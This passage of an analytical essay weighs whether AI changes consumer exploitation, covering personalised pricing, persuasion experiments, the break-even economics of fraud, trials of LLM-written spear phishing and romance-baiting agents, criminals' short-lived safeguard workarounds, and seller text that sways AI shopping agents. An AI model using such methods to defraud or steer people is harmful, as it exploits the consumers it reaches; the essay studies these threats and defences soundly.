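Bar-Gill's result depends on market power. He compares a seller that can't vary its price with one that varies it perfectly, and assumes that rivals don't undercut either. With enough competition, personal prices can help people who make mistakes, as they did the naive hotel guests. The arithmetic would also be the same for a car dealer who guessed correctly that a customer overrated a car. Bar-Gill explains why one sort of personal price is worse than another, but the claim that AI makes a difference in kind also requires that software, unlike people,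 can detect these mistakes.

### A model of products that charm at first

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar ask when better data turns from helping people to harming them. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is either good or bad. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them hides their faults for a while. One of their examples is mobile games, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them win early on.

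A good product never disappoints. A bad product eventually does, but a glossy bad product starts to disappoint only after its gloss has worn off. The user understands this, knows how common glossy products are, and correctly revises her opinion for each month that passes without a disappointment. Her only mistake is not realising that the platform has studied people like her and can tell which products will be glossy to her, so she infers nothing from which products it offers.

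Suppose a good game is worth $12 a month to a player and a bad one is worth nothing. Of 100 games, 50 are good, 25 are bad but glossy, and 25 are bad and not glossy. At first she can't tell them apart, so she expects any game to be worth $6 a month, and the platform charges $6. If the platform knows no more than she does, she breaks even on average.

Now suppose the platform can see which games are glossy and knows that all of them are bad. Of the 75 others, 50 are good, so a game without gloss is worth $8 a month on average.

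If gloss fades within days, the platform will offer her a game without it, because a glossy game would soon disappoint her and she would then pay nothing for it. The game without gloss has only a one-in-three chance of being bad. She starts by paying $6 for a game worth $8 on average, so the platform's data has helped her.

If gloss lasts for years, the platform does better with a glossy game. The player grows more confident as nothing goes wrong, because she reasons that a bad game without gloss would probably have disappointed her by now. That leaves the 50 good games and the 25 glossy ones. Although her game is worthless throughout, her estimate of the chance that it is good rises from one in two towards two in three, and the price rises with it, from $6 a month towards $8.

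Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Users gain from the platform's knowledge when gloss fades fast enough and lose from it when gloss lasts long enough. The platform makes more money either way. The turning points depend on how common gloss is, how quickly other bad products disappoint, and how heavily the platform discounts the future.

A platform can gain very little from exploiting a player compared with the harm it does her. Suppose it offers one glossy game and one without gloss. The gloss never fades, and a bad game without gloss disappoints the player, on average, after about as long as the platform looks ahead. Counting later months for less, the platform earns about $6.90 a month if it leads with the glossy game and about $6.85 if it leads with the other. The player loses the whole $6.90 in the first case and gains about $1.15 in the second, so leading with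 the glossy game leaves her about $8 a month worse off and earns the platform five cents more. A platform that cares only about revenue will lead with the glossy game, but even a slight risk to its reputation would deter it.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a longer list of products harms users when gloss lasts and the products all look about equally promising, because the platform is more likely to have something glossy to offer. If one game in four is glossy, a platform with two games has at least one glossy game 44% of the time, and a platform with ten games has one 94% of the time.

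The model's "pre-AI" platform understates what sellers knew before AI, because it knows no more about gloss than its customers do. Shops knew which sweets children would grab at the till long before AI, so the comparison should be between a seller that knows a good deal and one that knows more. With AI, the platform in the model gains its advantage from knowing which products will charm people, and it would do just as well with a game that charmed everybody. It needs to know about individuals only to the extent that different people fall for different things.

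The harm also depends on users not realising how much the platform knows. If they did realise, there could be an equilibrium in which they treated any offer except the most promising-looking product as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its knowledge at all, which would protect users from the glossy games, but they would also lose its help in finding good ones. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation would last once people were used to such platforms.

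### Whether sellers set personal prices

If knowing the individual adds power, the effect should be visible in prices. Early studies found some personal pricing. Bar-Gill cites a study by Aniko Hannak and co-authors that compared what 300 real consumers saw on 16 shopping and travel sites. It found personalisation on nine, with prices that sometimes differed by hundreds of dollars. He also mentions critics' objections that the insurer Allstate adjusted prices according to how likely a customer was to compare other offers. That comes close to charging people for limited attention, although some customers who don't shop around may be satisfied with their insurer.

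However, a larger European Commission study, published in 2018, found no consistent personalised pricing. Its mystery shoppers visited 160 online shops, and where prices did differ, the typical gap was under 2%. About three in five of the sites did personalise the order in which they showed products, so sellers seemed more willing to steer people towards products than to charge them different prices for the same one.

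The US Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies that supply pricing tools to hand over information about them. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and that the suppliers had at least 250 clients. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a new parent is shown more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings show that firms can buy tools for setting personal prices, but not how often shoppers pay more as a result, or how much more.

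Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, tried to find out directly in late 2025. They had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. Instacart replied that it varied prices at random and used no personal data, and it stopped the tests soon afterwards. If Instacart's account is right, the volunteers had found an experiment much like StubHub's rather than personal pricing.

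The most informative trial measured how much personal data was worth to the seller. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers are employers. They varied prices at random, used machine learning to predict what each customer would pay, and then tested the resulting prices in the field. Replacing the company's existing price with a better single price raised expected profit by 55%, and personal prices added another 19%. More than 60% of customers did better under personal prices than under the best single price, but customers as a group did worse.

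ZipRecruiter could gain something from knowing individual customers, but more from learning about its customers as a whole. Bar-Gill's argument depends on the distinction between tastes and mistakes, and neither the trial nor the official inquiries show which of them produced the extra 19%.

### Whether personal messages persuade better

Experiments on AI-written messages provide mixed evidence. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages tailored to specific psychological profiles. In studies of consumer products and political appeals with 1,788 participants, messages that matched the reader's profile were more influential than those that didn't.

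In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no such advantage. They gave GPT-4 demographic and political facts about each participant, and it wrote a political message on the spot. The messages changed opinions among the 8,587 participants, but the tailored ones did not change them significantly more than the generic ones.

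Personal facts may help a persuader more in conversation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, its persuasiveness was statistically indistinguishable from that of human debaters.

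*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence from a much larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Personalisation made only a small difference. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to use a better strategy, mattered far more, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

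The larger experiments deserve more weight on what personal data adds, because they compare personalised AI directly with generic AI. The debate study compares each version of GPT-4 with people. It found that one version beat humans and the other did not, which is weaker evidence that the two versions differ than a direct comparison would be.

But these experiments gave the software very little personal information. Knowing a person's age and politics is almost no help in predicting when she will give in to a sales pitch. Calo's firm would have records of years of purchases, including the ones she abandoned, and could combine them with a learned model of how people choose. Most of the experiments also measured opinions on public questions, and someone who changes her mind about a policy hasn't lost any money. The results count against the idea that a few personal facts make a chatbot irresistibly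 persuasive, but they leave the effect of a detailed behavioural record largely untested.

### The same data can find needs

People who are less worried about personalisation reply that data showing someone's weaknesses also show her needs. Bar-Gill accepts much of this. The same advert can be useful to one person and spam to another. A lender that can see from a borrower's phone use that she is reliable may offer her a cheaper loan, basing the price on the cost of serving her instead of the most she would pay.

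The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, goes further. Its *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026) presents personal prices as targeted discounts that let people buy things they couldn't afford at a single price. The lukewarm buyer in the table is one example. The ZipRecruiter trial also gives some support, since most customers did better, although employers buying a recruitment service may make fewer mistakes than people signing up for a gym.

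Bar-Gill answers that matching is efficient only when it gives people what they really want. Software can also match a person with something she wrongly thinks she wants. Suppose the product in the table normally sells for $120, and the seller offers the mistaken buyer a personal discount to $90. She would not have bought it at $120, but the discount leads her to buy it and lose $30. CCIA's argument covers mutually beneficial sales. This sale isn't mutually beneficial, but it would look the same in the seller's records as one that was.

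Not all the critics want personalisation to stop. In a response to commentators on their book, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) attribute both the benefits and the harms of algorithms largely to greater personalisation, consider the drawbacks of forbidding it, and regard unsophisticated consumers as especially vulnerable. They therefore differ from the optimists largely over how much of the extra money that a personalised system earns comes from people's tastes, and how much from their errors.

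### What evidence would settle the claim

Bar-Gill's health club example suggests one way to measure the proportion. A researcher could ask new gym members how often they expect to go, then compare their answers with the gym's attendance records. Software would set prices for a random half of the members, and the other half would pay a single price. If the software set higher prices for members who overestimated their attendance than for members who went equally often but predicted it accurately, it was charging for the mistake, even if nobody designed it to. If the two groups paid the same, the software was probably basing prices on something else, such as income.

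Messages need a different test, in which four sellers offer the same product. One AI agent gives everyone a generic pitch, a second knows what each customer needs, and a third has a detailed record of each customer's past purchases, including the ones they regretted. The fourth seller is a skilled human with the same record. The outcome to compare is the buyers' loss, measured by how many would reverse their choice after a neutral explanation and how much money they would save by doing so.

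If AI exploitation is different in kind, the third seller should do clearly more damage than the other three. If the human does as much damage with the same file, a person could also use the weaknesses the software found, and the software's advantage is cost and speed. If the generic pitch does as much damage as the third seller's, knowing the individual adds little, however persuasive AI is in other ways.

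To support Calo's idea of the "mass production of bias", a further trial would have to show that software can find a pattern psychologists have not described and correctly predict which new customers it will affect, along with their losses and the firm's profits. Large online sellers are well placed to run such trials, since many already run A/B tests. Besides sales, they would have to measure whether customers would buy the same thing again after someone had properly explained it to them.

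## The view that AI is the old exploitation at a lower cost

People who hold the lower-cost view would expect a skilled human with a customer's full record to do as much damage as an AI agent, but more slowly and at greater expense. They think AI agents use the same lies, flattery and false urgency that con artists have always used, and exploit the same weaknesses. A primer on AI and fraud, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Use of Generative AI in Scams* (2025), traces those weaknesses to circumstances unrelated to AI, such as travel or insecure work.

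The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known holders of something like this view. In a 2023 essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, they accepted that generative AI makes malicious uses cheaper, but wrote that in many much-discussed areas "it hasn't led to a novel set of malicious capabilities". Their longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), uses the example of phishing, in the ordinary sense of tricking people by email rather than Akerlof and Shiller's much broader sense. Researching someone and writing her a persuasive email are both everyday tasks, so an AI model can't distinguish an email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. They conclude that the main defences should be the ones people already use against human attackers, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training.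 They add that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

Lower costs can still cause harm, because mistakes that were once too expensive to exploit may now be worth exploiting.

### The break-even rule

An attempt to exploit someone pays when the chance of success, *p*, times the gain from success, *g*, exceeds the cost of the attempt, *c*:

*p* × *g* > *c*.

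Exploitation is profitable only if the success rate exceeds the cost of each attempt, *c*, divided by the gain from each success, *g*. Suppose a fraudster gains $500 from each victim. If a person makes each attempt and her time costs $5, more than 1% of attempts must succeed. If software makes each attempt for five cents, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The software could be far less persuasive than the person and still make the fraudster more money.

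The fall in cost matters most for people whom fraudsters used to leave alone:

| Target | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Average profit at $5 an attempt | Average profit at 5 cents an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting and well off | 5% | $500 | $20.00 | $24.95 |
| Cautious and well off | 0.2% | $500 | −$4.00 | $0.95 |
| Trusting and poor | 5% | $40 | −$3.00 | $1.95 |

Fraudsters were already targeting the trusting, well-off person, and software increases their profit from her by less than $5. The other two were safe because defrauding them would have taken $5 of someone's time and was likely to earn less than that. According to Phishing Tackle, a company that sells security training, targeted messages were expensive, so attackers mostly reserved them for finance directors and system administrators and sent everyone else a generic warning about a full mailbox.

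The same rule applies to lawful sellers, who can use a chatbot on customers who aren't worth a salesperson's time. But they also risk refunds, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and cheaper software doesn't reduce those risks.

### Why fraudsters wrote implausible messages

For years, fraudsters sent emails in which a supposed Nigerian prince offered the recipient a share of a fortune. Although almost everybody recognised the story as a scam, Cormac Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that telling such a bad story saved the fraudsters money. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer each person who replies, and most of those people will never pay. Herley calls them false positives, like healthy patients flagged by a medical test. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later.

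Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails and takes $2,000 from each victim. He can choose between an absurd story and a plausible one:

| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 200 | 10,000 |
| People who eventually pay | 30 | 50 |
| Profit if a person answers, at $20 per reply | $56,000 | −$100,000 |
| Profit if software answers, at 10 cents per reply | $59,980 | $99,000 |

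With human labour, the plausible story finds more victims but loses money, because 9,950 people take up the fraudster's time without paying. With software, the plausible story earns much more than the absurd one, and its 20 extra victims are people who would have dismissed the one about the prince.

Herley also shows that when potential victims are rarer, an attacker can profitably pursue a smaller share of them, because each one is hidden among more people who will never pay. AI weakens that protection too by making conversation cheaper, so a story that only a few people in a million would believe may become worth telling.

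Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied this argument to chatbots in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023). They thought researchers testing whether ChatGPT could write a better scam email were missing the main risk, because the labour of persuading people who reply is what limits fraud. However, software removes that limit only if it can continue the conversation until the victim pays. If a person has to take over partway, the fraudster still has a reason to deter doubters early.

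### Trials of AI-written phishing

Fraud is a good test of the lower-cost view because it is clear what the victim would have chosen on reflection. But the phishing trials mostly count link clicks, and many people who click lose nothing.

In 2023, human methods were still much more effective than AI at phishing. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues found in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) that 69% to 79% of recipients clicked on emails written using a human expert's rules, compared with 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT and 19% to 28% for generic ones.

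A year later the gap had closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. A generic scam email got clicks from 12% of its group. Emails by human experts got 54%, and so did emails that AI researched and wrote without help. When people checked and corrected the AI's emails, the figure was 56%. (The journal version, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same 101 people, so it isn't a second trial.)

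With about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty percentage points between the AI and the experts. It also used models from 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

The difference in cost was much larger. When the researchers did the software's work by hand, looking up a person and writing to her took them about 34 minutes. The software did it for about four cents. Their break-even model assumes that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, in the middle case, that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. The second figure comes from ordinary online marketing, because nobody had a good estimate for fraud. On these assumptions, an expert's email brings in an average of about $1.73 per recipient, and the software's $1.72. At Russian wages, the expert's half-hour costs $2.74, so she loses about a dollar on each email. The software's email costs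 14 cents, including a minute of somebody's time, and makes a profit of about $1.58. An attacker who spent $16,120 building the software would recover the money after about 10,200 targets.

However, the model overstates how much software saves. It counts half an hour of labour for every expert email, but in the trial the experts wrote one email and sent it to their whole group of 25. That labour cost about 11 cents per person, so the expert was about as cheap as the software. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one email would work as well on a larger and more varied group, and they are probably right. If so, software saves money by writing separate emails to people who have little in common. The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so it overstates every method's profit.

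Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of tailoring on 7,700 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The recipients were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). Given only each person's email address, the researchers' software collected public information about them and wrote them a personalised message. Phishing Tackle reports that these messages cost about three cents each and had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones.

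That is a much bigger effect than personal facts had in the experiments on political messages. One likely reason is that knowing a reader's profession adds little to an argument about policy, but makes a false sender look genuine in a phishing email. In the 101-person trial, about 40% of those who got AI emails and explained their reaction said that the personal details had made them trust the message. Fraudsters knew long before AI that personal details have this effect. The tripling shows the effect of tailoring, but it doesn't show that software tailors better than people do.

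AI-written emails also work on older people: Heiding and Lermen (2025) found that they compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers.

The phishing trials fit the lower-cost view well. By 2024, software was roughly as good at phishing as human experts, and it can now send everyone the kind of message that only a few people used to get.

### A week of conversation with a stranger

In romance-baiting fraud, a stranger spends weeks building a friendship or romance with the victim, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but contact targets and win their trust. Because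 this takes so much labour, the workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, as the break-even rule predicts.

The researchers then tested whether software could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was actually an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one described it as "a very good listener".

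If AI outperformed experienced fraudsters by that much, the lower-cost view would be incomplete, because AI would succeed more often as well as cost less. But the human partners in this study were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the AI's app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

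The interviews also count against the simplest version of the lower-cost view. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly for translating and drafting messages, but none described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. Senior staff also always handled the final stage, in which the victim pays, because syndicates thought it too important to delegate. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds.

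### What small-time criminals do with AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what criminals write to each other, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Most of the AI use they found was in schemes that were already heavily automated and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites, social-media bots and some romance scams. These schemes typically made money through volume, sometimes only a few hundred dollars a week. The researchers describe the effect so far as "intensification and scaling" of existing crime rather than a rupture.

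They also found signs that returns were falling. Forum members complained that too many people were running the same schemes and that targets had become warier. Some potential romance-scam victims had apparently started talking to chatbots instead. Other forum members advised a man who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more, because customers now suspected that everyone else was software.

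The break-even rule helps explain this. When an attempt becomes cheaper, more people try it, until the success rate falls close to the new break-even point. Cheaper fraud can therefore lead to many more attempts without making most fraudsters rich.

These forums are mainly for small-time criminals. Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little direct insight into corporate or consumer fraud by more professional groups, which cause some of the largest losses.

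### How the FBI counted AI fraud

The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first to count AI separately. It recorded 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Those complaints made up about 2% of the total of just over a million, and their losses about 4% of the $20.9 billion total.

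The figure is hard to interpret because a complaint counted if it referred to AI. Victims can report AI only if they noticed or suspected it, and a well-written message gives them little reason to suspect it. The FBI said the true number could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But a complaint might also mention AI because the fake investment was in an AI company. Even if a fraudster used AI, he might have taken the same money without it.

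The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and about $21,000 in all complaints. But investment scams, which tend to cause large losses, accounted for $632 million (about 70%) of the losses in the AI complaints and $8.6 billion (about 40%) of all losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative.

Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% from 2024 to 2025, while complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. Most of the growth in losses therefore came from more complaints, and the average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%. The lower-cost view would predict this pattern, but inflation, cryptocurrency and a greater willingness to report could also produce it.

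### Whether a big enough saving is a change in kind

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 essay objected that AI was "a step change", not just a way to cut costs, because it could tailor propaganda to each person and keep talking to them. Schneier and Raghavan also described "a change in both scope and scale", though they said scams themselves were nothing new.

The objection has some force, because for many people the attacker's costs were the only protection. The poor and cautious people in the table were safe because nobody had bothered to try defrauding them, not because they had any special defence against fraud.

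Cheap conversation also changes what it is sensible to believe. Weeks of attentive messages used to be fairly good evidence that someone was interested in you, since few people would spend that much time on a lie. They are much weaker evidence if software can write them for a few dollars. A person who goes on trusting them is now making a mistake, so the old trick will work on people whose habits used to serve them well.

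Defenders of the lower-cost view can accept all of this and reply that AI also makes detection cheaper. In the 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, and it caught 97.25%. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how often it would flag a legitimate one.

Under the break-even rule, a filter would have to stop 99% of attempts to cancel out a hundredfold fall in their cost. A filter that stops 97.25% of emails lets about one in 36 through, so a five-cent attempt with a $500 gain must fool at least 0.36% of the people it reaches, instead of 0.01%. That is much harder for the fraudster, but still easier than fooling the 1% he needed when an attempt cost $5 and nobody filtered anything.

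Filters are also much worse at detecting slow fraud. When Gressel and colleagues ran popular safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, the filters flagged none of them. Each message was friendly and harmless on its own, so the filters had little to detect until somebody mentioned money.

Other defences do not depend on recognising AI. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. It has reached more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is over $60,000 per person, so even an expensive phone call would be worthwhile. A scam that takes $40 from each of a million people would be much harder to fight this way, since each call might cost more than the loss it prevented.

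Even the safeguards on AI models help a little. Narayanan and Kapoor call them brittle but accept that they can deter casual attackers. Hughes and colleagues found forum members complaining that workarounds seldom lasted more than a week. A determined criminal can look for another, but searching takes time and so raises the cost of each attempt.

In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can use a new tool immediately, whereas organisations adopt one slowly. The first internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders until better software and faster repairs restored it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble unless governments and firms invest in defence. The view that AI only makes the old exploitation cheaper is therefore compatible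 with several years of increased harm.

### Counting attempts as well as victims

Total losses equal the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss per successful attempt. Official figures cover only successful attempts that somebody reported, so they can't show which of these three factors has changed.

Suppose fraudsters made 100,000 attempts last year and 1% of them worked, for 1,000 victims. This year there are 2,000 victims. The fraudsters may have doubled either the number of attempts or the success rate, with the other unchanged. Or they may have made ten million attempts with a success rate of 0.02%, one-fiftieth of last year's.

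Email providers, dating apps and phone companies have part of the missing information because they can count both the attempts they block and those they let through. Banks can see the payments. Linking attempts to payments for a sample of users would give a success rate, and a regular survey of randomly chosen people would count victims who never complain. The survey should also record income, to find out whether fraudsters now pursue people they used to ignore.

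To isolate the effect of AI, investigators would need better evidence than victims' guesses about whether AI was involved. Records seized from fraud operations may be the best source, because they should include failed conversations and might show which conversations software handled. If AI and experienced staff had worked on similar targets in the same operation, researchers could compare their success rates. Equal rates, with many more conversations per dollar for the AI, would support the lower-cost view. A much higher success rate for the AI would show that it had become better at fraud as well as cheaper.

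## The view that AI will protect consumers as much as it exploits them

Cheap software also helps the people whom fraudsters and sellers target. Someone who would never spend an hour reading a gym contract can have an AI agent read it in seconds and compare the gym's price with forty others. Optimists expect such help to offset most or all of the harm AI does to consumers. Some also think the harm has natural limits, because people guard their money and most sellers want repeat customers.

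### What already limits sellers

People can agree with a chatbot about a public policy or install an app for free, but many stop when they have to pay. StubHub's visitors often stopped when fees appeared late in the purchase. Such resistance reduces a seller's gain but doesn't always eliminate it, and StubHub still gained overall from showing the fees late.

A shop that depends on repeat custom can also lose future sales by misleading a customer. Suppose it makes an extra $140 by selling a shopper a $900 laptop when a $600 one would do, and would have made $400 from her later purchases. Misleading her is profitable only if the chance that she finds out and stays away is below 35%. Buyers often don't find out, and con artists don't need them to come back, so repeat custom protects people best when they buy from established firms and can easily judge what they are buying.

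An AI agent could make her more likely to find out, ideally before she pays. The legal scholars Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren argued for such software in a 2017 article, *Algorithmic Consumers*. They expected it to search, compare and buy for people, and to be less exposed than people to marketing aimed at human weaknesses.

Gabaix and Laibson's model of hidden charges shows roughly how much this could help. In the hotel example, the naive half of the guests paid $120 each and the others $90, including the trouble of avoiding the $40 charge for extras. Suppose that AI agents now warn nine in ten guests and cut that trouble from $10 to $1. Hotels then collect $40 from one guest in ten, an average of $4 per guest, so competition brings the room rate to $96. Guests with agents pay $97, including their trouble. The average cost of a stay falls from $105 to about $101.

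Some guests pay more, though. Those who were already careful pay $7 more than before because fewer naive guests subsidise their rooms, and the remaining naive guests pay $16 more, or $136. Hotels also keep the charge hidden. A hotel that advertised the price of its extras could charge no more than $1 for them, since guests would otherwise avoid them, while hiding the price still earns $4. If the extras had stayed as hard to avoid as before, hotels would have earned more by charging $10 openly, and everyone would have paid $100. So in this model, an agent that makes a charge easy to avoid can help keep it hidden.

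Assistants already talk some people out of purchases. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* reports a 2026 survey of Americans who shop with AI, in which 50.9% had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns, and 50.1% had switched from their usual brand at least sometimes because an AI recommended another. The figures don't measure whether the rejected products were bad or the recommended ones good. An assistant with that much influence could steer people as easily as protect them.

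### The gap between what people want and what their agents choose

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to make buying much easier by researching products and checking prices on their own. But they argue that instructions to an agent, like a contract, can never cover every situation. A consumer can't state her preference for every possible choice, so the agent has to fill in the gaps.

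An AI agent may fill in the gaps in its user's instructions badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of the company's employees, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Hadfield and Koh think such errors could leave owners with things that suit them less well, as if they had made the mistakes themselves. The errors could also stop market prices from reflecting what people want. Mistakes cancel out if each buyer is a tiny part of the market and agents' mistakes are random and unrelated, but they can distort prices if millions of agents lean towards the same marketplace, or if somebody manipulates them all in the same way.

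Imperfect agents can even help consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' choices differ from what their owners want but lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. Whether real shopping agents do more good than harm therefore depends partly on how large their mistakes are and how many agents share them.

### What shopping agents pick

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. They told three AI models to choose a good product for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices and ratings. The table shows how likely an agent is to choose a product after a single change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The figures for the top row and the scarcity badge come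 from the same statistical estimates as the others.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Badge saying only a few remain | no clear effect | no clear effect | 7% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |

Some of this supports the optimists. Sellers often hurry people by warning that stock is running out, but these warnings had no clear effect on two of the models and made the third less inclined to choose the product. All three were also less inclined to choose a product when its listing was an ad. They preferred cheaper and better-rated products, and their sensitivity to price was roughly what studies have found in human shoppers.

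The preference for the top row is harder to defend. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing sales, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it could raise its price by about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and giving them a plain ranked list instead of a web page didn't help either.

The agents also missed some easy bargains. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. The models made fewer of these mistakes when the price gap was larger, so the mistakes cost little, as when an agent misses a 1% discount on a $30 lamp and its owner loses 30 cents.

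Allouah and colleagues then tested what happens when a seller has an AI too. They gave a second model a screenshot of the shop and each product's market share, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was shopping, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Much of this increase came from six of the 24 combinations of product type and shopping model, where the share rose by between 9 and 24 points. There was no clear change in the other 18.

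These gains measure how much the rewritten descriptions steered choices, not whether the owners ended up with worse lamps or toothpaste. Only one seller's description was rewritten at a time, so the advantage might shrink if its rivals rewrote theirs too.

### Whether agents are easier to sway than people

Allouah and colleagues did not compare the models with people. They note that people also favour products that are at the top of a page or endorsed by the platform. But they infer that most models must differ from people in how strongly they respond, because the models differ so much from one another.

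*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) directly compares AI agents with people. The researchers gave 17 models pairs of similar products and sometimes added a line of text to one of them, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people chose between the same pairs. The researchers measured how much four cues (viewing order, rating, price and the added line) shifted the chance of choosing a product. The average shift was about 7 percentage points for people, 13 for the least sensitive model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 31 for the most sensitive, Claude Sonnet 4. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased and often respond to these cues far more than people do.

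However, their average counts a preference for cheaper and better-rated products as a susceptibility. A shopping agent ought to prefer the cheaper of two similar products, and although ratings are a poor guide to quality, they are better than nothing. The added lines are a fairer test of whether sellers can sway an agent, and their results are mixed. The lines shifted people's choices by 9.9 points. They shifted eight models by more than that, including Claude Sonnet 4 by 37 points and GPT-5 by 13, but the other nine by less, including o3 and GPT-5 Mini. The human figure is also fairly uncertain because it comes from only 30 people. And some of the lines, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", gave a good reason to buy.

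The lines had much more effect on most models when both products had the same price and rating, shifting GPT-4o's choices by 62 points. People did not take that version of the test, and they might also have used the lines to break the tie. An owner loses little if her agent chooses between two equally good products by picking the one labelled a best seller. But a seller that can win so many sales with one sentence has a strong reason to write it, whether or not it is true.

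Owners can reduce this effect through the instructions they give. When the instructions said that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the added lines had almost no effect. But agents took such instructions to extremes. When told that the user was on a tight budget, they largely ignored everything except price.

### How a platform and its sellers find the same weakness

A sales trick that works on one person may annoy the next, but copies of the same AI model tend to respond alike. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* argues that this makes an agent's biases much easier to exploit than people's, because a trick that works once will work on every customer who uses the same agent.

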